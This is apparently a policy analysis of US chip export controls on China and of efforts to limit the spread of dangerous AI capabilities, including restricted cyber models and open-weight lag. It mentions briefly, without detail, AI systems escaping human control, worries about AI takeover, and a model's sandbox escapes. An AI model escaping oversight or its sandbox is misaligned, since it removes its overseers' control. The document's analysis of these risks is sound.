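Developers train and run large AI models on chips that do many simple calculations at once. The Californian company Nvidia designs most of these chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. Manufacturers need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to make the most advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds them data quickly. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all HBM. The United States claims authority over many foreign products made with American technology, and the Netherlands and Japan adopted their own limits on chip-making equipment in 2023.

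The closest precedent is CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc from about 1950 to 1994. It was not based on a treaty. Its members had to agree unanimously on what to restrict, and each enforced the list itself. In the early 1980s, a Toshiba subsidiary and a Norwegian arms maker sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling equipment, which American officials said helped it make quieter submarine propellers. Soviet computers stayed years behind Western ones, but central planning would have held them back anyway, so nobody knows how much of the lag CoCom caused. A panel of the American national academies estimated that export controls cost the US economy about $9.3 billion in 1985.

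### The rules since 2022

In October 2022 BIS began requiring a licence to sell China any chip that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. It also restricted the equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia's two best AI chips, the A100 and H100, exceeded both limits, so the company designed the A800 and H800, which computed about as fast but exchanged data more slowly. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s over the next year.

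BIS stopped those sales in October 2023 with much stricter limits on computing speed. A companion rule, BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), revised the limits on equipment. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the computing speed of its H200 chip but moves data in and out of memory very quickly. The H20 is therefore weak for training models but very good for running them. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

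In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 too, which halted sales, but it reversed the policy three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, 2025). China then restricted H20 imports. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could also sell the far more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. American chipmakers have since received approval to sell about 880,000 chips, including H200s, to Chinese buyers, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026).

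American approval of H200 sales to Chinese customers has not ensured delivery. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that American regulators want these customers to use the chips only inside China, while the Chinese government has told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations. A company that obeyed both governments couldn't use the chips anywhere. Nvidia told investors that it was "effectively foreclosed" from the Chinese data-centre market.

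None of these rules clearly stopped a Chinese company from renting chips in another country. BIS addressed this with a rule, effective 19 November 2026, that requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which makes about 15,800 units. The threshold is therefore equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, compared with the many thousands needed to train a leading model.

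The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), adds that data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for sending AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though companies with American headquarters can report their shipments instead. The threshold does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those social media companies use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

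The rule also does not apply to data centres inside the United States. Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), told ChinaTalk that Chinese companies will therefore move their rented computing from Malaysia to Northern Virginia unless BIS acts again. He also expects smugglers to shift to countries the rule does not name, and thinks the US government should at least know about all very large purchases of AI chips worldwide.

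### Counting smuggled chips

Smugglers generally order chips through companies in third countries that appear to be the real users, and dealers in China, where selling the chips is legal, find the final buyers. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth, estimates how many chips had reached China this way by the end of 2025. It counts them in H100-equivalents, based on their speed in 8-bit operations, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

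Epoch AI estimates the same quantity in two ways. The first starts with chips that left legitimate supply chains. Indictments and news investigations from 2024 and 2025 describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents as diverted or missing, nearly nine-tenths of them in two cases. In one, prosecutors accuse people linked to the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, though in the indictment they explicitly allege only that $510 million worth reached China. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company under criminal investigation, which imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia found about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites, and the remaining 50,000 may not have gone to China.

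Epoch AI reduces the total to allow for false or overstated allegations, then increases it to allow for undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators detect about a quarter of the flow, with a range from 10% to 80% (a footnote gives 60% as the upper end). Nobody has measured this rate for chips, so Epoch AI relied partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. The estimate depends heavily on the rate, as a rough calculation shows. If half of the 282,000 chips in the allegations reached China and investigators found a quarter of all smuggling, the total would be 564,000 (282,000 × 0.5 / 0.25). A detection rate of 10% would raise that to 1.4 million, and 60% would lower it to 235,000. Epoch AI's full calculation gives about 530,000.

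The other method starts with the number of dealers. Reporters for the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times each found between 70 and 100 of them in 2024. Epoch AI multiplies the likely number of dealers by the likely sales per dealer, which range from 204 to 12,000 chips a year, and adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, which gives about 700,000. Combining the two methods gives 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

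The two routes agree, which is reassuring, but both rely on the same few newspapers and probably count some of the same chips. Customs data provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the Supermicro case's ratio of computing power to price, the $3.2 billion gap for Malaysia alone would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

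### What 660,000 chips say about the controls

The central estimate is that smuggled chips provide about a third of all the AI computing power in China and about 3% of the world's. That is half as much as China has from all other sources, so smuggling raised its stock by about 50%. A critic could reasonably call that a failure of the controls, but smuggling's share can also look large because the controls kept China's other sources small.

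The leak rate depends on how many chips China would have had without the controls. Nvidia said in 2023 that China usually provided 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. Had China obtained a fifth of the world's AI computing power, it would have had about 4.4 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Excluding smuggled chips, it had about 1.3 million. Smuggled chips filled about 21% of the 3.1 million gap, or between 9% and 52% using the ends of Epoch AI's interval for smuggling. The controls therefore probably stopped most of the flow across the border, although this conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that China would have obtained a fifth of the world's computing power.

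The smuggled chips were also scattered. The 660,000 chips are comparable to the entire stock of xAI, a leading American AI company, but Chinese dealers described typical orders of 200 or 300. ChinaTalk questions how much of this hardware could work in large clusters, because Nvidia would not repair it. The controls therefore suit Toner's frontier target much better than a fixed-capability one, because a small laboratory can manage with a few hundred chips.

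Smuggling seems to have grown as the rules multiplied. Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025 is 480,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, three times its estimate for 2024. Some of the increase came from the temporary ban on the H20, when more than $1 billion worth of banned chips reportedly entered China in about three months. McGuire also says the Trump administration had not been enforcing the anti-smuggling rules it inherited, so the increase doesn't show what determined enforcement could achieve.

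### Renting chips abroad

After BIS blocked sales of the A800 and H800 to China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose quickly in the ranking of chip importers. Some of those chips went on to China, while others stayed in data centres that served Chinese customers. The Korea Times reports that Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data-centre capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor.

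ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Chinese chipmakers supplied about 904,000, legal imports 460,000 and smugglers 452,000. Chinese companies rented the other 1.03 million abroad. This is the largest and least certain part of the estimate, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. ChinaTalk guessed at the size of known projects, then multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered ones. It asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their computing power served Chinese customers, but none would say.

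A colleague made a separate estimate based on the needs of Chinese AI models and reached almost the same total, but that gives little evidence of how much of it Chinese companies rented. Other estimates of the rented share are lower. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts it at 24%, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*. The historian Chris Miller puts it at a fifth in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem* and says it could have reached a third in 2027.

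If ChinaTalk is right, rented chips filled another third of the gap of 3.1 million, so smuggling and renting together replaced more than half of what the controls took away. ChinaTalk thinks the rented chips are too far from their users to be suitable for large training runs, but that seems doubtful, because the chips in a training run mostly communicate with each other. Chris Miller notes reports that ByteDance and Alibaba have trained models overseas.

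Renting is still better for Washington than smuggling, because a landlord can cut off a tenant, while a smuggled chip can stay in use for years. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that in the first weeks of the new rule, the Chinese AI developer Moonshot abandoned a $150 million lease in Indonesia, and that some chip distributors refuse to supply anyone who rents to Chinese companies. It also cites a Reuters report that another developer, Zhipu, may postpone its next model from November 2026 to the first quarter of 2027 or later because of the restrictions. Such a postponement would be unusually direct evidence that the restrictions cause delay, but AI companies often miss release dates, and Zhipu may still find chips elsewhere.

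### Seven months behind

American companies have developed every model that has set a record since 2023 on Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many tests. Chinese models have trailed by four to fourteen months, and by seven on average. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, for example, scored 145.3 in September 2025, slightly less than OpenAI's o3, which had come out five months earlier. By the end of that year, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 154.0. In *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), RAND expected Chinese models to catch up during 2025, but they didn't on this index. Chris Miller still described China as behind in December 2026.

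The lag doesn't measure how much the controls delayed China. Epoch AI's comparison starts after the controls did, so it can't show whether the lag was smaller before them. A shortage of good chips can hardly explain the lag in 2023, because Chinese companies could buy chips nearly as good as the unrestricted ones until October of that year. They went on using those chips for years. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, reported training the model it released in December 2024 on 2,048 H800s.

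Chinese firms may also have fewer chips because they have less money. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so they would have bought fewer chips even without export controls. However, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. He may have been complaining for effect, but he was in a position to know. Even with a severe chip shortage, the lag may be short because a follower can read the leader's papers and train on the output of its products.

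The earlier formula for a technology whose cost keeps falling gives a rough estimate of the delay. Suppose the effective computing power behind the best models, counting both more chips and better methods, grows tenfold a year. Epoch AI calculates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of about 7. A developer with a seventh of the leader's computing power would be ln 7 / ln 10 years behind, or about ten months. If China would have had a fifth of the total without the controls, with the extra share coming from the United States, the ratio would have been about 3 and the lag about six months, so the controls would account for roughly four months of the delay.

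If growth is only threefold a year, the same calculation gives about nine months. The calculation treats each country as a single developer and ignores talent and copying, so it is only a plausibility check. It still suggests that the controls have delayed China's best models by months rather than years. The delay could grow as the chips from before 2023 wear out, especially if the new limit on renting holds.

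American companies used the time to build data centres, which increased their lead. Official announcements of the rules mention military advantage and technological leadership, but not any defences against dangerous AI to be finished before China catches up.

### Did the controls build up Huawei?

Critics say that the United States has given China's chip industry customers, which it needed most. Before 2022, Chinese AI companies could buy Nvidia's chips and had little reason to struggle with domestic ones, and a chipmaker without demanding customers has trouble finding its mistakes. Now these companies have to buy domestic chips, and their money pays for research that would otherwise have happened in California. David Shin of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses told Korea JoongAng Daily that the controls may hurt China in the short term but will probably speed up its drive for self-sufficiency.

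China's chip industry would not disappear if the United States lifted its export controls. By ChinaTalk's figures, Chinese chips now make up the largest share of the AI computing power inside China. Analysts at Bernstein expect Nvidia's share of the Chinese market to fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8%, according to Tom's Hardware. China's third state fund for the chip industry, which began in 2024 with 344 billion yuan, was about as large as the first two combined. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, spends more than $27 billion a year on research. One of its executives claimed in 2025 that Chinese firms had largely overcome the restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.

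The usual reply is that China wanted self-sufficiency long before 2022. It started the first of those state funds in 2014 and published its industrial plan, *Made in China 2025*, in 2015, and Huawei announced its Ascend AI chips in 2018. Beijing has also discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips when Washington allowed them. IFP therefore argues that American sales would do little to keep Huawei out of its home market, because the Chinese government would reserve customers for Huawei anyway. The reply is persuasive that China wanted self-sufficiency, but less persuasive about how fast it would have progressed. Governments often fail to achieve such plans, and private Chinese companies kept buying from Nvidia for years after 2015.

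Huawei's output matters more than either side's view of Chinese intentions. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Its latest design has about half the computing speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Adjusted for speed, Huawei's output would equal 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei's software is also less mature, so its chips probably perform worse in practice than their specifications suggest. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they can get them.

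Even the 4% depends on foreign parts, some of them obtained by getting around the controls. Huawei's best chip of 2025 contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will use foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. McGuire says China has illicitly had millions of chips made at TSMC. The November rule is meant to prevent this by requiring Chinese designers to get licences for advanced chips.

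Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (November 2026) puts the capacity of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 81,000 H100-equivalents and its cost at $6.4 billion. It has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Colossus 2 therefore has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, more than two-fifths of the computing capacity that ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies can use, including what they rent.

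The critics are therefore right that the controls on chips gave Huawei a market, but the controls on machines and memory have so far kept it from supplying that market. Their objection would have been much stronger if the United States had blocked finished chips while selling China the equipment to make them. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. Such forecasts can be wrong. In 2023, Huawei released a phone with a Chinese-made processor more advanced than many American officials had thought possible.

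CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that if looser controls let China buy three million H200s, it would gain more AI computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. If that is right, the controls deny China the equivalent of several years of its own chip production, even though they have delayed Chinese models by much less.

### Doing more with fewer chips

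Another objection is that hardware matters less as developers learn to use it better. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, scored 145.1 on Epoch AI's index. xAI's Grok 3, released nine months earlier, scored 138.7, although Epoch AI estimates that its training took about eighty times as much computation. The shortage of chips may even have encouraged Chinese developers to find methods that need less computation. Many of these developers publish their models for anyone to download.

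This objection is very strong against a fixed-capability target. If the computation needed for a given level of ability keeps falling, a small stock of smuggled or Chinese chips will eventually be enough, however well BIS enforces its rules. The objection is weaker against a frontier target, because American companies can copy an efficient method and run it on more chips. If everyone's chips become three times as useful, the ratio between the two countries stays the same. Computing power also limits how many experiments a company can run and how many customers it can serve, which a test score for one model doesn't measure.

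### What the controls cost and what they are for

So far the controls have cost Nvidia little. It lost most of its Chinese sales, and the H20 ban alone forced it to write off $4.5 billion. But demand elsewhere exceeds supply, so other customers buy the chips that China can't. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that Nvidia expects $130 billion of revenue in its fourth quarter without assuming any from Chinese data centres. The loss could be much larger if demand outside China falls, or if Huawei begins to sell widely abroad.

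The controls have burdened other companies too. Data-centre owners in Southeast Asia bought chips for Chinese tenants they may now have to turn away. BIS maintains that large-scale renting to Chinese companies has broken its rules since 2023. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a lawyer's commentary in The National Law Review, treats that claim with some mockery because the earlier rule never expressly mentioned renting. Suppliers now have to ask who a data centre's customers are and who owns them. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use software that verifies the location of their chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Such tools might also help governments verify compliance with an agreement on AI.

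In four years the controls have grown from limits on a few chips to questions about a customer's customers. This supports the objection that enforcement becomes increasingly intrusive, but the evidence would be stronger if the leaks had continued under serious enforcement.

American officials have never settled on one purpose for the chip controls. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies. BIS described the chips it restricted as critical for military advantage. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the real aim is to win the competition to build advanced AI. In 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology.

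How well the controls have worked depends on the aim they are judged against. If the aim was to keep AI chips from the Chinese military, they have probably failed, because hundreds of thousands of chips have been smuggled and a military project may need only a few hundred. If the aim was to stay ahead in total computing power, the United States is well ahead, with about seven times China's share. The aim of keeping Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia conflicts with the controls themselves, and Beijing is now working against it too. If the aim was the longest possible lead in AI models, Chinese models lag by about seven months, though nobody knows how much of that lag the controls caused.

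## AI models: keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading

Export controls on chips limit who can build an advanced AI model, but a finished model is a file, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it did. Developers and governments worry that criminals and terrorists will get models that can find flaws in software or explain how to make a virus more dangerous, so they restrict access to the models as well as the chips.

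### Ways to limit access

The strictest option is to keep a model inside the company that made it. A developer can instead give it first to chosen defenders, such as companies that maintain widely used software, so they can fix security flaws before attackers have the same model.

Most leading models are available to the public but hosted, meaning that customers send requests to the developer's computers and get answers back. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious ones and close accounts. It can also relax these limits for people with a good reason. For example, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, lets approved security professionals work without some of its safeguards against cyber misuse, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026).

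All these restrictions depend on the developer not publishing the model's weights (its trained parameters) and not letting anyone steal them. People who download an open-weight model run it on their own machines, where the developer can't see or refuse their requests. So even if one company hosts its model carefully, its restrictions only delay the spread of dangerous capabilities until another company releases an open-weight model that is about as good.

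### Why a dangerous capability gets cheaper

The best model of each year tends to cost more to train than the last, but matching any particular model gets cheaper, partly because researchers find better methods. The transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, let thousands of chips work on a text at once, whereas earlier designs read it word by word. Chips also do more calculations per dollar each year. And a developer who trains a new model on a stronger model's answers saves much of the work of learning to produce them, so offering a model to customers also helps imitators. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

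Suppose the best model costs $1 billion to train, that this cost triples every year, and that the cost of matching a given model falls to a third every year (the numbers are invented). In three years, training the best model would cost $27 billion, which only a few companies could pay, while matching today's best would cost about $37 million, which thousands could pay. The number of developers to watch would stay small under a policy that targets the frontier but grow every year under one that targets a fixed capability.

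Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which a small nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks AI is developing that way.

Her distinction matters because the risk of misuse depends on whether a model reaches a fixed level of capability. A model that could help a novice make smallpox stays just as dangerous after better models appear. Frontier targets suit other aims, such as tracking how close companies are to human-level AI or verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

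By the earlier formula, making a fixed capability ten times as expensive delays its spread by about 2.1 years if costs fall threefold a year, but by only about 1.3 years if they fall sixfold. Both rates appear in published estimates of how quickly better methods reduce the computation needed. Cheaper chips would shorten the delay further.

### Three views of nonproliferation

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes the most ambitious restrictions. Dan Hendrycks is an AI-safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They want the superpowers to deter each other from racing for dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. A separate part of their strategy, nonproliferation, is aimed at terrorists and small pariah states, and they think it is in every nation's interest.

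They would treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need licences that name the recipient, officials would visit data centres to count the chips, and the chips could report their location. Developers would guard their weights against theft and screen for malicious use, much as companies that make DNA to order check for known pathogens.

Hendrycks and colleagues support the emphasis on chips by citing a correlation of over 95% between the computation used to train a model and its performance on standard tests. As with the chip controls on China, this evidence supports a frontier target much better than a fixed-capability one. A terrorist group also doesn't need to train a model if somebody else publishes one.

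Toner reads the proposal as a call to prevent access indefinitely. The paper does say that the standoff between superpowers is not meant to last for decades, but that statement is about deterrence, not the rules aimed at terrorists.

Toner agrees with advocates of nonproliferation that AI could make terrorist attacks much easier, that some people will attempt them, and that one success could be catastrophic. But she rejects permanent restriction and wants governments to use the adaptation buffer, the interval before a known danger becomes widely available, to prepare. Governments could help power companies rework their computer security, screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment and fund vaccines that work against many viruses, and much of this work requires no AI.

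She describes two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay wide availability a little, and she approves of developers keeping their newest models private, with open equivalents arriving months or years later. The other is to start preparing sooner by forecasting which capabilities are coming. She thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had said its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help.

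Toner doesn't promise that this will be enough. AI could advance too quickly, or somebody could discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She is also less confident that people could adapt to AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience with that problem.

Kapoor and Narayanan, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, expect less from restrictions. They think the gap between the best models and publicly available ones is at most a few months. If so, the urgent task is *resilience*, which they define as the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. They want governments to pay for security testing at schools, hospitals and power grids, reward people who report flaws, and control the materials and equipment needed for a biological attack.

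Kapoor and Narayanan's best example is software that automatically searches other software for flaws. For years such tools have found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone could download them. They became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the internet's early years were rough, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. The example applies less well to disease, because nobody can deliver a vaccine to millions of people overnight the way a company can send a repair to millions of computers.

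The three proposals have more in common than their wording suggests. Toner supports short delays. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders more time. Toner suspects that many people who call for nonproliferation really want a delay of a year or two. In her experience, they worry at least as much about AI systems taking over as about terrorists, but talk about terrorists because that sounds more respectable.

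The disagreement is mainly about what should happen when the first delay runs out, but it also depends on how long defences take to build. If a defence takes two years on average, and the chance of finishing it is the same every month, a six-month delay gives a 22% chance of having it in time, and a one-year delay gives 39%. If the defence takes five months on average, a six-month delay gives 70%. A few months could therefore help a lot with repairing software but very little with developing a universal flu vaccine.

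### How long the buffer is

The usual measure of the buffer is how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Unlike in most cases, the counterfactual is fairly clear, because anyone could have downloaded the weights on the first day if the developer had published them. The lag therefore roughly measures the delay for people who want their own copy. It doesn't cover people who misuse a hosted model.

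In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index of general capability. The previous October, it had put the lag at about three months.

The UK government's AI Security Institute found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months before them. According to the institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. The Decoder reports that the institute warns defenders now have less time to prepare, and that open models are also much cheaper to run.

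The newest estimate of the lag in cyber capabilities, made by Epoch AI in October 2026, is slightly longer, at six to seven months. Epoch AI rated GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open-weight model. This doesn't show the gap has widened again, because the two organisations use different tests and the new figure is within or close to the British range. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

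These figures support Kapoor and Narayanan's "few months", or slightly more for hacking. They are also much lower than the 1.3 to 2.1 years that a tenfold cost handicap should produce. Either the developers of open-weight models have a much smaller handicap, or they make up for it by copying.

### Mythos Preview and its chosen defenders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and write programs to exploit them without human guidance. It withheld the model from the public but, through a scheme called Project Glasswing, gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation (Help Net Security, *Anthropic*, 2026). In June it extended the scheme to about 150 more (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

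OpenAI used a narrower restriction for GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026. Ordinary customers can use the model, but only a small group of testers can use its full cyber functions. Most users lose much less this way than they would if OpenAI withheld the whole model. However, a volunteer who maintains a small but important program is still unlikely to be one of the testers.

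Anthropic's lead over its closest rival was short. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the UK institute's simulated cyberattacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second to complete one of them, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. By 29 May, less than two months after Anthropic's announcement, Epoch AI was using GPT-5.5 as a point of comparison.

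The lead over models that anyone can download was longer. Six to seven months before Epoch AI's October comparison is mid-March to mid-April, around the time Mythos Preview was announced, so GLM-5.3 may match the models just before Mythos Preview rather than Mythos Preview itself. By this rough estimate, the chosen defenders had about six months, and possibly more, before anyone could download an equivalent. Anthropic also released Mythos 5.2 in November and says it is better at finding flaws than its predecessor, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*.

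### Many flaws, few repairs

Large companies used the time well, at least at first. Anthropic reported in May that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, included more than five times as many fixes as usual in its latest release. However, the May update doesn't give the total number of flaws the partners had fixed, and these companies chose which successes to report.

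Progress on open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain, has been much slower. Anthropic searched more than 1,000 such projects itself and reports the results to their maintainers. It publishes running totals on a dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reproduces some of the totals for May.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
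|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known repairs | 97 | 629 |
| Reports without a known repair | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reports that led to a repair rose from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic sent about 650 reports a month and maintainers repaired about 100 flaws a month. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

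Some of the reports in the backlog don't describe real flaws. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, but Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without that review. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a program for transferring data, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Curl is only one project, but if half of the unreviewed reports are wrong, about 2,800 real flaws remain, and clearing them would still take well over two years.

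Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, is harsher. His *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 repairs among 37,966 findings, or about 0.6%, and only 15 new repairs since September. The 217 are the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, but Anthropic's dashboard for the same date counts 629 repairs. Dividing by 37,966 is also unfair, because that figure includes every suspicion the models produced before anyone checked it, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains. Garrity is still right that flaws have been found much faster than they have been repaired.

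Outsiders can't check much of this. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to keep details of unrepaired flaws secret, since attackers could use them. It publishes a coded fingerprint of each finding so that others can later confirm that nobody altered the record, but this doesn't help them judge now how serious the flaws are.

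Garrity also reports that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws he credits Anthropic with finding. He takes this as evidence against claims of danger. It could equally mean that the restriction worked, because attackers without such a model would have trouble finding these flaws first. The figure also covers only published flaws, so it is weak evidence about the unrepaired ones.

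### Why the head start was not enough

A shortage of people, not of access to the model, slowed the work of checking and repairing flaws. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. In October it said it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws, Poireault reports. It has since offered maintainers a tool that lets them request a scan and sort the results themselves. This removes the bottleneck in Anthropic's own review by giving more work to maintainers who were already overloaded.

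Companies that repair their own code can fix flaws much faster. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic security product used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to repair over 2,100 flaws. This weakens the case for Glasswing a little, since defenders could evidently do a lot without Mythos Preview. It also suggests that funding engineers at open-source projects would have achieved more than a few more months of exclusive access. Anthropic has started to support maintainers through a partnership with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project.

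A fix protects only the people who install it. In open-source software, the fixed code often becomes public before users receive the update, and an attacker can study it to learn what was wrong. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes into working attacks during this interval, for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. The buffer therefore has to be long enough for maintainers to write fixes and for users to install them. Anthropic advises software makers to release fixes more often and to make updates as easy as possible to install.

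So the time was probably worth having for the large partners. But most of the known work on open-source software still has to be done, and downloadable models are close to the level of capability at which Anthropic thought it necessary to restrict access.

### What a longer buffer would take

Governments could try to lengthen the buffer, but the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so decisions by Anthropic or OpenAI can't delay them much. Limits on chips may slow those companies somewhat. Beyond that, Kapoor and Narayanan think a government serious about nonproliferation would have to restrict open-weight models, and even hosted access to capable ones. They challenge supporters to say where they would stop, and whether they would require approval for every new model or limit the movement of researchers between countries. Unlike the rules on nuclear material, rules on a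 fixed AI capability would need rebuilding every few years, because each new method makes the capability available to more people.

So far this escalation is mostly a prediction. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk and rumours about licences for AI companies, which is thin evidence. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of some closed models, but it doesn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. That leaves out the models that are hardest to control once published. The prediction looks more plausible for chips, where the American rules have already widened considerably.

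Restricting open-weight models would also take them away from defenders such as Hugging Face, which needed one to investigate the July break-in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, calls this overstated because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The Glasswing figures support Papadatos's point that defenders are slow. But a hospital that can't change quickly also gains little from a delay of a few months, unless somebody pays for the security work and starts it at once.

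Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments neglect that work because a president can restrict a handful of companies by executive order, whereas resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies and local bodies. They add that relying on restriction makes its failure worse, since one discovery that makes training much cheaper could end the delay before anyone has prepared.

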